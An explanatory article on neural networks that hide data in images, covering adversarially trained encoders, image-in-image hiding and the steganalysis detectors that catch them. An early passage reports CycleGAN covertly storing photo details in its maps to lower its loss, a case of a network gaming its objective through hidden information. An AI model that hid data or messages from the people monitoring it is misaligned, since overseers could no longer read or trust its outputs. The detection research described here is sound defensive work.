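# Neural networks that learn to hide data in images, by design and by accident

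## What it means to hide data in an image

Data hiding means storing a message in the pixels of a picture so that the picture still looks ordinary. Engineers long wrote the rules for this by hand. In *Generating steganographic images via adversarial training*, Hayes and Danezis (2017) used neural networks for the whole task. Neural networks are programs whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. An encoder network wrote the message into the image, a decoder network read it out, and training produced a code that neither author had specified. In *HiDDeN*, Zhu, Kaplan and colleagues (2018) trained networks whose messages survived damage to the image.

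Those networks were rewarded for hiding data, but CycleGAN learned to do it without being instructed to. It was trained to turn aerial photographs into maps and back again, and was penalised for any difference between the original photograph and the one rebuilt from the map. It reduced this penalty partly by storing details of the photograph in the map, in a pattern too faint for a person to notice.

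### Pixels and their lowest bits

A greyscale image is a grid of whole numbers, one per pixel, running from 0 (black) to 255 (white). A colour image has three such grids, or channels, usually for red, green and blue. Computers store each value as eight binary digits, or bits, so 150 is 10010110. The last bit is worth only 1, and flipping it turns 150 into 151, a change nobody can see. In least-significant-bit hiding, the sender therefore overwrites the last bit of each pixel value with one bit of the message, and the recipient reads the last bits back in order.

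Senders nearly always encrypt a message before hiding it, as Hayes and Danezis note, so the bits look random and each has an even chance of matching the digit already in place. About half the values stay the same, and the other half move up or down by 1. Subtracting the image before hiding (the cover image) from the image after hiding (the encoded image) leaves the residual, here a grid of 0, 1 and −1. Its mean squared error, the average of the squared changes, is ½ × 0² + ½ × 1² = 0.5.

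Researchers usually convert that figure into a peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR, measured in decibels:

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(255² / mean squared error)

For an error of 0.5, this gives 10 log₁₀(130,050), or about 51 dB. A higher PSNR means less change. Overwriting the last two digits doubles the message but raises the mean squared error to about 2.5, which lowers the PSNR to 44 dB. At 30 dB, the typical pixel is off by about 8 levels out of 255. PSNR doesn't depend on where the changes fall, so a fine grain spread over a lawn and a smudge in a clear sky can get the same score.

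A program that counts pixel values may still detect a change that the eye misses. Replacing the last binary digit with a random one turns a pixel of 150 into 150 or 151 with equal probability, and does the same to a pixel of 151. In an ordinary photograph, the numbers of 150s and 151s usually differ somewhat. Once a message fills the image, the two counts become nearly equal, as do those for 152 and 153 and every other such pair. Zhu and colleagues cite this kind of statistical trace to explain why others can reliably detect least-significant-bit hiding, even at 51 dB.

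Later hand-designed methods choose their pixels more carefully. They assign each pixel a penalty for being altered, then look for the set of alterations that carries the message with the lowest total penalty. HUGO, a 2010 method that is a common baseline for the neural systems, sets low penalties along edges and in rough texture, where a small change is hard to tell from the surrounding detail, and high penalties in smooth areas.

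### Going unnoticed and surviving damage

People hide data in images for two reasons. Steganography is for secret communication, so an observer who inspects the image should not suspect that it holds a message. Encryption alone does not achieve this, because an encrypted file protects its contents but reveals that someone is sending a secret. Watermarking is for attaching a short identifying message that lasts. A photographer may not mind everyone knowing that her pictures carry a mark, provided the mark is still legible after someone crops the picture, blurs it or saves it again at lower quality.

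In both settings the recipient normally has only the encoded image. A recipient who also had the cover image could read the message much more easily by subtracting the cover from the encoded image and looking at the residual.

Zhu and colleagues judge a hiding method on capacity, secrecy and robustness. Capacity is the size of the message relative to the image, in bits per pixel. A 100-bit message in a greyscale image of 32 by 32 pixels uses 100/1,024, or about 0.1, bits per pixel. Papers calculate this differently. Zhu and colleagues also divide by the number of colour channels, so the same message in a colour image of that size would come to about 0.03. Least-significant-bit hiding reaches 1 bit per pixel in greyscale. Hayes and Danezis say steganographic methods in general can successfully hide around 0.4 bits per pixel.

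Secrecy is measured by how often a detector is right. Deciding whether an image contains hidden data is called steganalysis, and the usual tool is a classifier trained on cover and encoded images. If half the test images carry a message, the sender wants the classifier's accuracy to be 50%, which is no better than guessing. Some papers report PSNR as a proxy for secrecy because they assume smaller changes are harder to detect. The counting attack on last digits is a good reason not to rely too heavily on that assumption.

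Robustness is measured by bit accuracy, the share of message bits that the decoder gets right after some specified damage. Here too, guessing scores 50%. Even at 95% bit accuracy, a 30-bit message arrives without errors only about 21% of the time if errors are independent. Error-correcting codes add redundant bits so that the decoder can correct some errors. The simplest method is to send every bit three times and take a majority vote, which cuts a 10% error rate to 2.8% but uses up two thirds of the capacity.

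Message length, secrecy and robustness conflict with one another. A longer message needs more changes to the picture, which make it easier to detect, and a message that must survive damage needs redundancy or stronger changes. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2021) therefore describe the field as a three-way trade-off in *A Brief Survey on Deep Learning Based Data Hiding*. Steganography gives up robustness for secrecy, and often assumes that the image will reach its recipient unaltered. Watermarking uses a tiny message, and sometimes a detectable one, so that the message can survive damage.

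### Training an encoder and a decoder together

A designer who uses neural networks to hide data defines a loss, a number that is large when the networks do badly, instead of choosing which pixels to alter. Training starts with random weights. For each batch of images, the program computes the loss and its derivative with respect to every weight, which is how fast the loss changes as that weight changes. It then uses gradient descent to move each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process with a new batch.

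A common loss for data hiding, which Zhang and colleagues trace to work from 2017, has two terms:

loss = ‖encoded image − cover image‖ + β ‖decoded message − original message‖

The double bars denote a distance, and the designer chooses the weight β. With β at zero, the encoder could get a perfect score by copying the cover image and hiding nothing. With β very large, it could change the image drastically as long as the decoder read the message correctly. Values in between push the networks towards changes that are small but that the decoder can still read. Designers move a system towards steganography or watermarking by changing such weights, adding terms, or simulating damage between the encoder and the decoder.

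The encoder and decoder have to train together. When the decoder misreads a bit, the derivative of that error passes back through the decoder to the pixels of the encoded image, showing how each pixel should change to reduce the error. The derivative then continues back to the encoder's weights. Training therefore moves the encoder towards patterns the decoder responds to, while the decoder adjusts to the patterns the encoder currently makes. The resulting code depends largely on the networks' initial weights. Zhu and colleagues report that identical architectures, started from different random weights, learn very different ways of embedding a message.

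Distance in pixel values is a poor guide to what looks wrong, for the same reason that PSNR is. Many systems therefore add a third network, a discriminator, which estimates the probability that an image is an encoded one. Training improves the discriminator on labelled examples and changes the encoder so that the discriminator does worse. Hayes and Danezis alternate these updates from batch to batch. The aim is for the discriminator to give every image a probability of one half. A discriminator that was always wrong would not help the sender, because anyone could reverse its answers to get a perfect detector.

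Discriminators came from image generation, where they are trained to tell generated pictures from real ones. CycleGAN's discriminators push its maps to look like real maps, but they aren't trained to detect hidden data. Zhang and colleagues caution that even when a system is trained against its own discriminator for hidden data, a steganalysis classifier trained independently may still detect what it hides.

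### Why a network can read what an eye cannot

All of this assumes that a decoder can detect changes of one or two levels in 255. The first evidence that networks are this sensitive came from a defect, their vulnerability to adversarial examples. These are inputs that someone has altered almost invisibly so that a network gives a very different output, for instance classifying a picture with high confidence as something it plainly does not show. In the usual method, as Zhu and colleagues describe it, the attacker works out whether to raise or lower each pixel's value to increase the network's score for the wrong answer, then makes all these small changes at once.

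A simplified detector shows why such small changes are enough. Suppose it multiplies each pixel value by +1 or −1, according to a fixed pattern, and adds up the results. A colour image of 128 by 128 pixels has 49,152 values. Changing each value by 1 in a random direction typically shifts the sum by only about 220, the square root of 49,152, because the changes mostly cancel. If the directions follow the pattern instead, the sum shifts by the full 49,152. A person would see the same faint grain in both cases. Real networks are not simple sums, but they also combine evidence from thousands of pixels, and a weak pattern that matches their weights across the whole image can affect the output more than the visible content does.

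Zhu and colleagues reasoned that if tiny perturbations can make a network give a wrong answer, similar perturbations should be able to carry useful information to it. Hiding data is in one respect easier than attacking a network, because the decoder can be trained to read the perturbations, while an attacker has to take the target network as it is. The perturbations also need not be fragile, since earlier researchers had printed adversarial examples, photographed the prints and found that the network still misclassified them.

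Zhang and colleagues give a more specific explanation for the gap between eyes and networks. They attribute it to networks' sensitivity to high-frequency content, relying on experiments that some of them had published separately.

### Spatial frequency and JPEG

Frequency here means spatial frequency, or how rapidly brightness varies across an image. A clear sky is almost all low frequency. Grass, fabric and sensor noise contain a lot of high frequency, and a checkerboard of single pixels has the highest frequency possible. People are fairly good at seeing a slight difference in brightness over a broad area, but bad at judging the exact strength of fine variations.

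JPEG, the most common format for photographs, saves space by exploiting this weakness. It first separates brightness from colour and usually stores the colour at reduced resolution. It then cuts each channel into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and applies the discrete cosine transform, which rewrites the 64 pixel values of a block as amounts, called coefficients, of 64 fixed wave patterns. One pattern is flat and records the block's average, and the rest range from gradual shading to fine checks. The transform loses nothing apart from negligible arithmetic error, because the 64 coefficients determine the 64 pixel values exactly.

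The loss comes from rounding. JPEG divides each coefficient by a step size and stores the result rounded to a whole number. Opening the file multiplies that number by the step size again. With a step of 16, a coefficient of 30 is stored as 2 and comes back as 32. With a step of 99, it is stored as 0 and lost. Steps are generally larger for higher frequencies. ISO/IEC's *Examples and guidelines* (1993), an annex to the JPEG standard, contains sample tables of steps derived from experiments on what people can see. In the table for brightness, the steps range from 10 at the low-frequency end to 121 near the high-frequency end. Watson's *Visually optimal DCT quantization matrices for individual images* explains that the standard prescribes no table, so the user supplies one, which is stored or sent with the image.

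JPEG's rounding destroys a message hidden in the last digits. Such a message changes about 32 of a block's 64 values by 1, so the squared changes add up to about 32. The cosine transform preserves that total and spreads it over 64 coefficients, changing a typical coefficient by about 0.7. With rounding steps of 10 to 121, nearly all the coefficients round to the same number as they would without the message. A learned code has the same problem if it relies on faint high-frequency patterns, because JPEG first discards the detail people are least likely to miss.

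To find a code that survives JPEG compression, Zhu and colleagues put differentiable approximations of JPEG between the encoder and the decoder during training. They could not use JPEG itself because it rounds numbers. The output of rounding stays constant when the input changes slightly, then jumps, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere and gradient descent cannot use the decoder's errors to correct the encoder.

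## Three networks trained against each other: Hayes and Danezis, 2017

The three-network design has a precedent in encryption. In *Learning to Protect Communications with Adversarial Neural Cryptography*, Abadi and Andersen (2016) trained three neural networks named after stock characters in cryptography textbooks. Alice sent Bob a message while Eve eavesdropped. Alice received a 16-bit message and a fresh 16-bit key, and put out 16 numbers. Bob received those numbers and the key, but Eve received only the numbers. Nobody gave the networks an encryption algorithm. Alice and Bob's loss was lowest when Bob recovered the message and Eve did no better than chance.

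Eve's term in the loss was ((8 − number of bits Eve gets wrong) / 8)², which is zero when Eve gets exactly 8 of the 16 bits wrong. Abadi and Andersen did not aim for all 16 to be wrong, because Eve could then flip every bit of its output and be completely right at the next update.

In 14 of 20 training runs, Bob made almost no errors by the end, while Eve got more than 7.3 of the 16 bits wrong. Abadi and Andersen then froze Alice and Bob and trained five new Eves from scratch against each pair, for up to 250,000 steps. The new Eves got only 6.1 bits wrong on average, and 4.67 in the worst case for Alice and Bob, so the code was less safe than the original Eve's results had suggested. Abadi and Andersen named steganography as a possible next task, and Hayes and Danezis built a system for it the following year.

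### The game and its losses

Eve has an easier job in steganography because it only has to tell whether there is a message, not read it. *Recent Advances of Image Steganography with Generative Adversarial Networks* (Liu, Ke and colleagues, 2019) describes the classical version of this game, the prisoners' problem, in which two prisoners in separate cells may write to each other but a warden monitors everything they send.

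In the system of Hayes and Danezis, Alice takes a cover image and a message and produces an encoded image. Bob takes the encoded image and produces a reading of the message. Eve takes an image of either kind and produces p, the probability that it contains a message. Each network has its own loss:

Bob's loss = distance between the message and Bob's reading of it

Eve's loss = −log p for an encoded image, or −log(1 − p) for a cover image

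Alice's loss = λ₁ × distance between cover and encoded image + λ₂ × Bob's loss − λ₃ × Eve's loss

The designer chooses the three weights λ. Hayes and Danezis print a plus sign before the last term, which, taken literally, would reward Alice for helping Eve. The minus sign comes from *Steganography using a 3-player game* (Yedroudj, Comby and Chaumont, 2019), in which specialists in steganalysis critique and rebuild the system.

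If Eve's weights never changed, the formula would reward Alice for making encoded images that Eve confidently labelled clean. But Eve keeps learning, and its next updates would reverse those answers. Training can settle only when Eve cannot tell the two kinds of image apart and must give both the same p. Its average loss is then −½ log p − ½ log(1 − p), which is smallest at p = ½. This is why Hayes and Danezis make one half Alice's target. Abadi and Andersen wrote the equivalent target directly into their loss, whereas here it depends on Eve continuing to learn.

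Alice's network first joins the cover's pixel values and the message bits into one list. A fully connected layer, in which every output depends on every input, mixes them, and four more layers enlarge the result into a picture. Alice therefore redraws the whole image instead of adding a pattern to it. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels and a 100-bit message, the fully connected layer has 3,172 inputs and 4,096 outputs, which gives it about 13 million weights. Yedroudj and colleagues blame such layers for limiting the system to tiny images.

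Bob has four convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image, and a final layer with one output per message bit. Eve is nearly a copy of Bob with a different final layer. A conference reviewer of Hayes and Danezis's paper asked how Bob could recover the message if an almost identical network could not even detect it. Part of the answer is that Alice is trained to help Bob and defeat Eve. Alice and Bob adjust to each other, and *Deep Learning in steganography and steganalysis from 2015 to 2018* (2019) describes their game as cooperative. Eve, however, has to learn a code that Alice keeps changing. The reviewer still had a point, because another network of the same size could in principle read anything Bob can.

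### What the training curves showed

Hayes and Danezis ran the system on 32-by-32 images from CelebA, a collection of photographs of celebrities' faces, and BOSS, a set of 10,000 greyscale photographs from a 2010 steganalysis competition. The messages were 100 to 400 bits long, or about 0.1 to 0.4 bits per pixel. After about 150 training steps, Bob decoded nearly 100% of the message on CelebA and 99.8% on BOSS.

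Eve's loss stayed at about 1.4 throughout, which is the value for guessing. If Eve gives each image a ½ probability of being encoded, the loss per image is −log ½, or 0.69. The total for one cover image and one encoded image is then 1.39. One reviewer mistakenly took the loss to mean that Eve misclassified almost everything.

A flat line at that level is weaker evidence of secrecy than it looks. A network with random weights also tends to give a p near one half, so Eve's loss would start at about 1.4 even if Alice hid the data badly. The line could mean that Alice evaded a capable detector, or that Eve never learned to detect hidden data well. The same reviewer pointed out that 150 steps of 32 images each are less than one pass through the training set. Those steps cover at most 4,800 images, whereas Abadi and Andersen had trained their replacement Eves for up to 250,000 steps.

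### Testing with other detectors

When Hayes and Danezis trained a new Eve of the same design on images from an Alice that had finished training, it classified 79% of BOSS images and 90% of CelebA images correctly. The Eve trained alongside Alice had done no better than chance.

Hayes and Danezis also used ATS, a detector from Lerch-Hostalot and Megías's *Unsupervised Steganalysis Based on Artificial Training Sets* (2016). ATS needs no labelled examples, but its user must know the hiding method and roughly how long the messages are. The user hides a new message in every suspect image, then hides another on top, and keeps all three versions of the set. A classifier learns to tell the original set from the one with two added messages, and the user then applies it to the set with one added message. In that set, an image that started clean contains one message and should resemble the original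 set, while an image that already had a message contains two and should resemble the set with two added. The classifier uses 500 statistics of each image, selected from more than 34,000.

Hayes and Danezis ran ATS on images from Alice and from three hand-designed methods, HUGO, WOW and S-UNIWARD, all at 0.4 bits per pixel. Like HUGO, WOW and S-UNIWARD use penalties for altering pixels. WOW calculates its penalties with directional filters, which give clean edges a high penalty because their pixels are predictable along the edge. S-UNIWARD is a later method by the same research group. The table gives the share of BOSS images that ATS classified correctly, along with the results Lerch-Hostalot and Megías had obtained on the full-size photographs.

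| Hiding method | ATS accuracy, Hayes and Danezis | ATS accuracy, Lerch-Hostalot and Megías |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0.83 | not tested |
| S-UNIWARD | 0.77 | not tested |
| WOW | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| HUGO | 0.66 | 0.87 |

Hayes and Danezis's system did worse on this test than all three methods it was compared with, including one that was seven years old. ATS misclassified 17% of images when Alice hid the data and 34% when HUGO did. The gap to S-UNIWARD was only six percentage points, which is respectable for a method that a network learned in 150 steps without any rules about texture or edges. Still, Hayes and Danezis are generous in describing the system as competitive with the state of the art.

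The second column also gives a reason not to treat 0.66 as HUGO's general level of safety. A full-size BOSS photograph has 512 by 512 pixels, 256 times as many as the small images, so at the same number of bits per pixel it gives a detector far more evidence. This is probably the main reason ATS did so much better in its designers' own tests.

Yedroudj and colleagues think ATS was the wrong detector. Lerch-Hostalot and Megías designed it for cases where an investigator has no training images from the same source as the suspect ones, but here such images were available. It also relies on each added message shifting an image's statistics in the same direction, which may not happen when an embedding adapts to its detector. If it didn't happen with Alice's images, 0.83 would understate how detectable they were.

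### Why Eve missed what other detectors found

Alice improves by following the derivative of Eve's output with respect to each pixel. An attacker uses the same information to construct an adversarial example, and both methods are limited because they fit their output to one set of weights. ATS relies on statistics that were not part of Alice's loss, so training did not push Alice to preserve them.

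Eve also had a harder learning problem than a detector trained after Alice is frozen. Alice changed between Eve's updates, so a clue that worked on one batch might not work on the next. A later detector can be trained for as long as needed on a fixed method of hiding data. A real sender faces detectors of the later kind, because the sender trains the system once and then uses it, while an opponent can keep collecting images and training detectors.

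Liu and colleagues give a definition of security that doesn't depend on any particular detector. It compares the probability distribution of cover images with that of encoded images, using the relative entropy

D = average over cover images of log(probability as a cover image / probability as an encoded image)

If D is zero, the distributions are identical and no detector can beat guessing. But Eve may also stay at 50% because it failed to find a difference that exists, so its score doesn't show that D is zero. One detector that reliably beats 50% is enough to show that D is above zero, so the 0.83 from ATS is stronger evidence than the flat training curve.

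A second reviewer of the conference paper had predicted that a stronger detector would probably catch Alice. Yedroudj and colleagues tested this with a similar system that used only convolutional layers and worked on images of 256 by 256 pixels. Its Eve was Yedroudj-Net, a much stronger steganalysis network that they had designed earlier. Bob read every bit correctly at up to 1 bit per pixel. But when they trained a fresh Yedroudj-Net on the finished system's images, it detected hidden messages with between 96% and almost 98% accuracy, even at only 0.2 bits per pixel. They attribute this to the size of the changes Alice made.

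They then limited Alice to changing each pixel by at most 1 and gave Bob an extra network for separating the added pattern from the photograph. This version could carry about 0.3 bits per pixel after error correction, and the fresh detector's error rate rose to about 11%. The hand-designed methods WOW and S-UNIWARD were still much harder to detect at the same message length, with error rates of 22.4% and 27.3%.

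Yedroudj and colleagues also tried CovPool-Net, a detector with a different architecture that had played no part in training. Its error rate was 11.3%, against 10.8% for the fresh copy of Yedroudj-Net. If Alice had learned to exploit a blind spot in Yedroudj-Net's architecture, CovPool-Net should have done noticeably better. Eve seems to have failed because it trained alongside Alice, whereas the fresh copy, which had the same design, trained afterwards.

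### A code that only one pair can read

Alice and Bob's code is private because training has a vast number of equally good solutions. In any working code, the patterns that stand for the first and second message bits can be swapped in both Alice and Bob without changing the losses. For 100 bits there are 100! such orderings, about 10¹⁵⁸, before counting any change to the patterns themselves. Abadi and Andersen make the same argument about encryption, where any rearrangement of the key works equally well provided Alice and Bob use the same one. The random starting weights determine which solution a pair reaches, so there is no reason to expect a Bob from another training run to decode this Alice's images.

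Two people who want to communicate must therefore train one pair of networks and share it. Hayes and Danezis sent the trained model to a second machine, where it recovered 99.1% of the messages. They treat the weights, the architecture and the training images as the shared secret, in place of a conventional key.

Yedroudj and colleagues object that this secret is almost 70 Mb in size and, more seriously, that it is the same for every image. Specialists strongly advise against reusing a key, because the hidden patterns then recur from one image to the next and a detector can learn them. Abadi and Andersen's Alice received a new key with each message. Yedroudj and colleagues brought back changing keys by using a key to scatter the message bits over a grid the size of the image, so that the same picture and message produce a different encoded image under each key. Their first system already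 did this, and the detector still caught it at least 96% of the time, so key reuse cannot have been the only weakness of the design.

A more basic obstacle is that Alice's pixel values are not whole numbers. An ordinary image file would store 150.3 as 150, and Yedroudj and colleagues found that Bob no longer read the message correctly after this rounding. The high recovery rates therefore apply to images that Alice could not have sent in a standard format. The networks failed to converge when rounding was included from the start of training, because it blocks gradient descent just as JPEG's rounding does. Yedroudj and colleagues instead trained without rounding until the losses had settled, then added it for roughly 50,000 more iterations so that Alice and Bob could adapt to whole-number pixels.

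## A whole picture hidden inside another: Baluja's networks and the detectors that followed

Hayes and Danezis judged their networks by the share of message bits that Bob read correctly. A hidden picture tolerates more error, because a recipient can still see what it shows when every pixel is slightly wrong. Baluja (2017), in *Hiding Images in Plain Sight*, relied on that tolerance to hide a colour photograph inside another of the same size. His system had no discriminator, so training did not reward the networks for escaping detection.

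### Three networks and two errors

A preparation network first converts the secret image's colours into three channels of features that are easier to store compactly. In one of Baluja's examples, one channel responds mainly to edges and textures. A hiding network then combines these channels with the cover image to produce the encoded image. Baluja tried more than 30 designs for this network, and the best had five convolutional layers with filters of 3 by 3, 4 by 4 and 5 by 5 pixels. These two networks form the encoder. The decoder, which Baluja calls the reveal network, receives only the encoded image.

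The loss has the usual two terms for data hiding, but the secret is a picture instead of bits, and β again weights the error in the recovered secret. All three networks train together on random pairs of photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. The error in the recovered secret affects the weights of all three networks, while the error in the encoded image affects only the preparation and hiding networks, because the reveal network runs after the encoded image is made.

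During training, Baluja also added a little noise to the encoded image, enough to flip the last binary digit of some values. A code that relied only on last digits would have failed. The noise probably also made the reveal network tolerant of rounding to whole numbers, which had stopped Bob from reading Alice's images.

### How close the two pictures come

Baluja tested the system on 1,000 pairs of ImageNet photographs kept out of training. The table gives the average error per colour value, in levels out of 256. For comparison, the last row gives his results for a simple hand-designed method that overwrites the last four binary digits of each cover value with the first four of the matching secret value.

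| Method | Error in encoded image | Error in recovered secret |
|---|---|---|
| Networks, β = 0.75 | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Networks, β = 1.00 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Networks, β = 1.25 | 6.4 | 2.8 |
| Overwriting four digits | 5.4 | 4.0 |

At β = 0.75 and β = 1, the networks produced smaller errors than the overwriting method in both the cover and the secret image. Raising β to 1.25 more than doubled the cover's error and reduced the secret's by only 0.4 levels.

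Replacing one random number between 0 and 15 with another changes it by 5.3 on average, which nearly accounts for the overwriting method's error of 5.4. Baluja attributes that error to a difference between the first and last binary digits of natural images, but this explanation is hardly needed. A fairer comparison with the networks would overwrite three digits instead of four. By the same arithmetic, that would change the cover by about 2.6 levels, close to the networks' 2.8, but the recovered secret would be off by about 8 levels, against their 3.6.

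The system does worse on pictures unlike its training photographs. When Baluja used a plain white cover, the recovered secret was extremely noisy. A NIPS reviewer of *Hiding Images in Plain Sight* (2017) noticed ringing, a ripple beside edges, even in encoded photographs, and worried that anyone who intercepted such an image could tell directly that it contained hidden data.

### Where the secret is stored

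To find out where the information was stored, Baluja flipped one bit at a time in one colour channel, across the whole encoded image, and ran the result through the reveal network. Flipping a bit in the blue channel disturbed red, green and blue in the recovered secret. The size of the disturbance also did not follow the bits' usual order of importance, from first to last. The networks had spread the secret over all three channels and all eight bits.

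This explains why StegExpose did little better than guessing when Baluja ran it on his images. StegExpose is a public tool that combines several older tests for messages in the last digits, including one based on counting pairs of neighbouring values. *SteganoGAN* (2019), which describes a network that hides strings of bits, reports a similar result. With messages of up to 4.4 bits per pixel, StegExpose scored 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Both results show that the networks do not hide data in the way StegExpose was built to find, but they are weak evidence that other detectors would fail too.

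Baluja also asked what someone with the original cover could learn. That person could compute the residual, which showed almost nothing when Baluja amplified it five times. At 20 times, one residual strongly resembled the cover, another was a mixture of cover and secret, and a third showed recognisable features of the secret. These are visible without the reveal network. Baluja then added a third term to the loss that penalised correlation between the residual and the secret. This removed many of the secret's features from the residual but made the reconstructions worse, with duller reds in one example.

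### Does the image really carry 24 bits per pixel?

A colour pixel takes 3 × 8 = 24 bits to store, so a secret picture the same size as its cover nominally carries 24 bits per pixel. Li, Liu and colleagues (2023) credit Baluja with that rate in *Smaller Is Bigger*. It is 60 times the 0.4 bits per pixel that Hayes and Danezis took as usual. But 24 bits per pixel is the secret's uncompressed size. The recipient would get that much information only if every possible picture were equally likely to be the secret and every pixel value were recovered exactly.

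The nominal figure is impossible because, for a given cover, a decoder can distinguish only as many messages as there are different encoded images. At β = 1, the encoder changes each value by 3.0 levels on average. Whole-number changes of that average size have an entropy of at most about 4.0 bits each. With three channels per pixel, no code that changes the cover this little can carry more than about 12 bits per pixel.

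The true amount is probably far below 12, because neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be similar. JPEG files commonly store a photograph in a few bits per pixel or less with little visible loss. Baluja's own estimate, for which he gives no derivation, falls in the same range. He wrote that detectors could already find messages of 0.1 bits per pixel and that his rates were 10 to 40 times higher, which is between 1 and 4 bits per pixel.

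An image of uniform random noise is a direct test, because its pixels cannot be predicted from one another and it contains a full 24 bits of information per pixel. When Baluja hid such an image, the networks recovered it badly. The test isn't quite fair, since the networks had trained only on photographs and might do somewhat better if trained on noise. Baluja expected the difficulty to remain, though. He noted that if the sender shuffled the secret image's pixels, the system would need retraining and the secret would still be substantially harder to encode, because the networks could no longer use local structure.

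Another NIPS reviewer asked whether the reveal network was filling in the picture from what it had learned about how images look. Li and colleagues' experiments suggest that a reveal network can do this. Their hiding network shrinks a secret of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels to a faint code of 256 by 256, one sixteenth of the area, and adds the code to a small region of the cover. Another network finds the region, and a reveal network expands the code to full size. The recovered secrets had a PSNR of about 33 dB. Widening the reveal network's layers from 48 to 80 features raised the PSNR from 31.4 to 33.2 dB. Li and colleagues explain that the reveal network stores additional image information in its weights. The recipient gets those weights once, in advance, so the encoded images don't need to contain them.

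Sixteen such codes fit side by side in one cover, and Li and colleagues report the result as 16 × 24 = 384 bits per pixel. This figure measures the size of the images the recipient sees, not the data stored in the cover, which has only 24 bits per pixel.

They set the rate by counting how many secret pictures a method can hide before the recovered pictures fall below a chosen quality. Baluja's method can hide three at a threshold of 32 dB and five at 26 dB. These counts rise to four and six if the recipient cleans up the results with a separately trained image-restoration network. That network works on pictures the recipient has already recovered, so it cannot add to what the sender hid. SteganoGAN's 4.4 bits per pixel is more meaningful than 24 for comparing capacities, because knowing about photographs doesn't help a decoder guess an arbitrary string of bits.

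### Encoding the secret without seeing the cover

Baluja's hiding network sees the cover and the secret together, so its code for the secret depends on both and nobody can examine it alone. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *UDH*, short for universal deep hiding, gave the encoder only the secret. It turns the secret into a faint pattern, and the sender adds this to any cover:

encoded image = cover image + pattern made from the secret

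The decoder must then find the pattern in a photograph that the encoder never received. Zhang, Benz and colleagues attribute the decoder's success to a difference in spatial frequency. Photographs contain mostly low frequencies, so a pattern of fine, rapid variation stands out to a network in almost any photograph.

The abstract of *UDH* describes the method's performance as comparable to that of systems that see the cover. When Li and colleagues retrained UDH and Baluja's system, UDH changed the cover less, with a PSNR of about 40 dB against 38, but recovered the secret less well, at about 36 dB against 39. An encoder that never sees the cover also cannot avoid changing smooth areas such as clear skies. Li and colleagues found that UDH left horizontal stripes when it hid four secrets in one image.

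In return, UDH lets a sender compute one pattern and add it to any number of images, which suits watermarking large collections of pictures and videos. It also still works when the brightness of the encoded image shifts uniformly, and Zhang, Benz and colleagues used it to send pictures from a screen to a camera. Baluja did not intend his system for lossy formats such as JPEG, and in a later print-and-photograph test his method decoded no better than chance.

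The NeurIPS meta-review of *UDH* (2020) recommended publication but cautioned that the word "steganography" might be misleading for the paper. Hiding a whole picture makes it much harder to avoid suspicion.

### What trained detectors find

Baluja had himself trained detectors on untouched ImageNet photographs and on encoded images from his finished system, giving them each pixel as 24 separate binary digits. They classified between 90% and 95% of images correctly, whereas StegExpose's accuracy had been close to chance. The same detectors were right more than 99% of the time about images that hid data by overwriting the last binary digits of each color value, even when only one digit per value had changed.

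Baluja extended the work in a later journal paper, *Hiding images within images*, where he wrote that "we do not attempt to conceal the existence of a hidden message" (quoted in Mallet and Bas, 2026, *On the Possible Detectability of Image-in-Image Steganography*). He aimed only to obscure its content. Some of his successors claimed more. HiNet, a widely used system from 2021, was advertised as having high security as well as large capacity. It is an invertible neural network, which hides the secret when run forwards and recovers it when run backwards.

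Mallet and Bas tested their detector on three invertible systems (HiNet, PRIS and DeepMIH), Baluja's networks, and Weng and colleagues' system, which was designed for video. They made 2,500 encoded images with each. The detector does not use the hiding network or its decoder, but its final classifier trains on labelled clean and encoded images from the same system it is tested on.

The detector treats the encoded image as a mixture of two pictures and tries to separate them. A wavelet transform first splits each colour channel into one coarse version and three sets of fine detail, 12 parts in all. Principal component analysis then combines these parts and ranks the combinations by how much they vary. The combinations that vary most show mostly the cover, so Mallet and Bas keep two that vary little. Independent component analysis, which can also separate two voices recorded by two microphones,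 splits these two into statistically independent signals. A standard classifier then uses only eight numbers: the mean, standard deviation, skewness and kurtosis of each signal.

One of the 2017 reviewers asked whether methods for separating layered images could decode Baluja's pictures directly. For HiNet, at least, the separated signals visibly contain parts of the secret. Baluja's system was the hardest of the five to detect this way, at 62% accuracy. Mallet and Bas suggest that systems working directly on pixels are less vulnerable to a wavelet-based detector. They also chose which two components to keep based on which gave the best results on HiNet.

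They then replaced the eight numbers with the Spatial Rich Model (SRM), a large set of hand-designed statistics about neighbouring pixels that dates from 2012. Accuracy rose above 99% for every system except Baluja's, which the SRM detected 80% of the time.

In a larger comparison, *Stego Battlefield*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested seven systems for hiding pictures, including Baluja's and UDH, against eight detectors, one that used SRM and seven that were neural networks. The covers came from ALASKA#2, a steganalysis collection, and DIV2K, a smaller set of high-quality photographs. They report F1 scores, which combine the share of encoded images a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. A perfect detector scores 1. With equal numbers of clean and encoded images, tossing a coin scores 0.5 and calling every image encoded scores 0.67.

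The table compares the two studies. Its F1 scores are for ALASKA#2. StegNet is one of the two strongest neural detectors.

| Hiding system | Eight numbers, accuracy (Mallet and Bas) | SRM, accuracy (Mallet and Bas) | SRM, F1 (Sun and colleagues) | StegNet, F1 (Sun and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baluja | 61.83% | 80.06% | 0.764 | 0.986 |
| UDH | not tested | not tested | 0.892 | 1.000 |
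| HiNet | 80.31% | 99.02% | 0.848 | 1.000 |
| DeepMIH | 82.58% | 99.92% | 0.588 | 0.997 |
| PRIS | 84.62% | 99.96% | 0.971 | 1.000 |
| Weng and colleagues | 74.96% | 99.64% | not tested | not tested |

A detector based on SRM was almost never wrong about DeepMIH in Mallet and Bas's test but barely useful against it in Sun and colleagues' test. The two studies used different covers, different classifiers and separately trained copies of DeepMIH. The covers may matter most. Mallet and Bas took theirs from COCO, whose photographs are distributed as JPEG files, and JPEG compression leaves regular traces that later changes to the pixels disturb. Whatever the cause, a detection rate for one system on one set of photographs is a poor predictor of the rate for other systems or photographs.

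The neural detectors give clearer results, at least when they have trained on the right examples. Their results also cast doubt on PSNR as a measure of secrecy. In Sun and colleagues' tests, DeepMIH's encoded images had a PSNR of 44 dB and Baluja's had 33 dB, yet the detector StegNet scored slightly higher on DeepMIH's.

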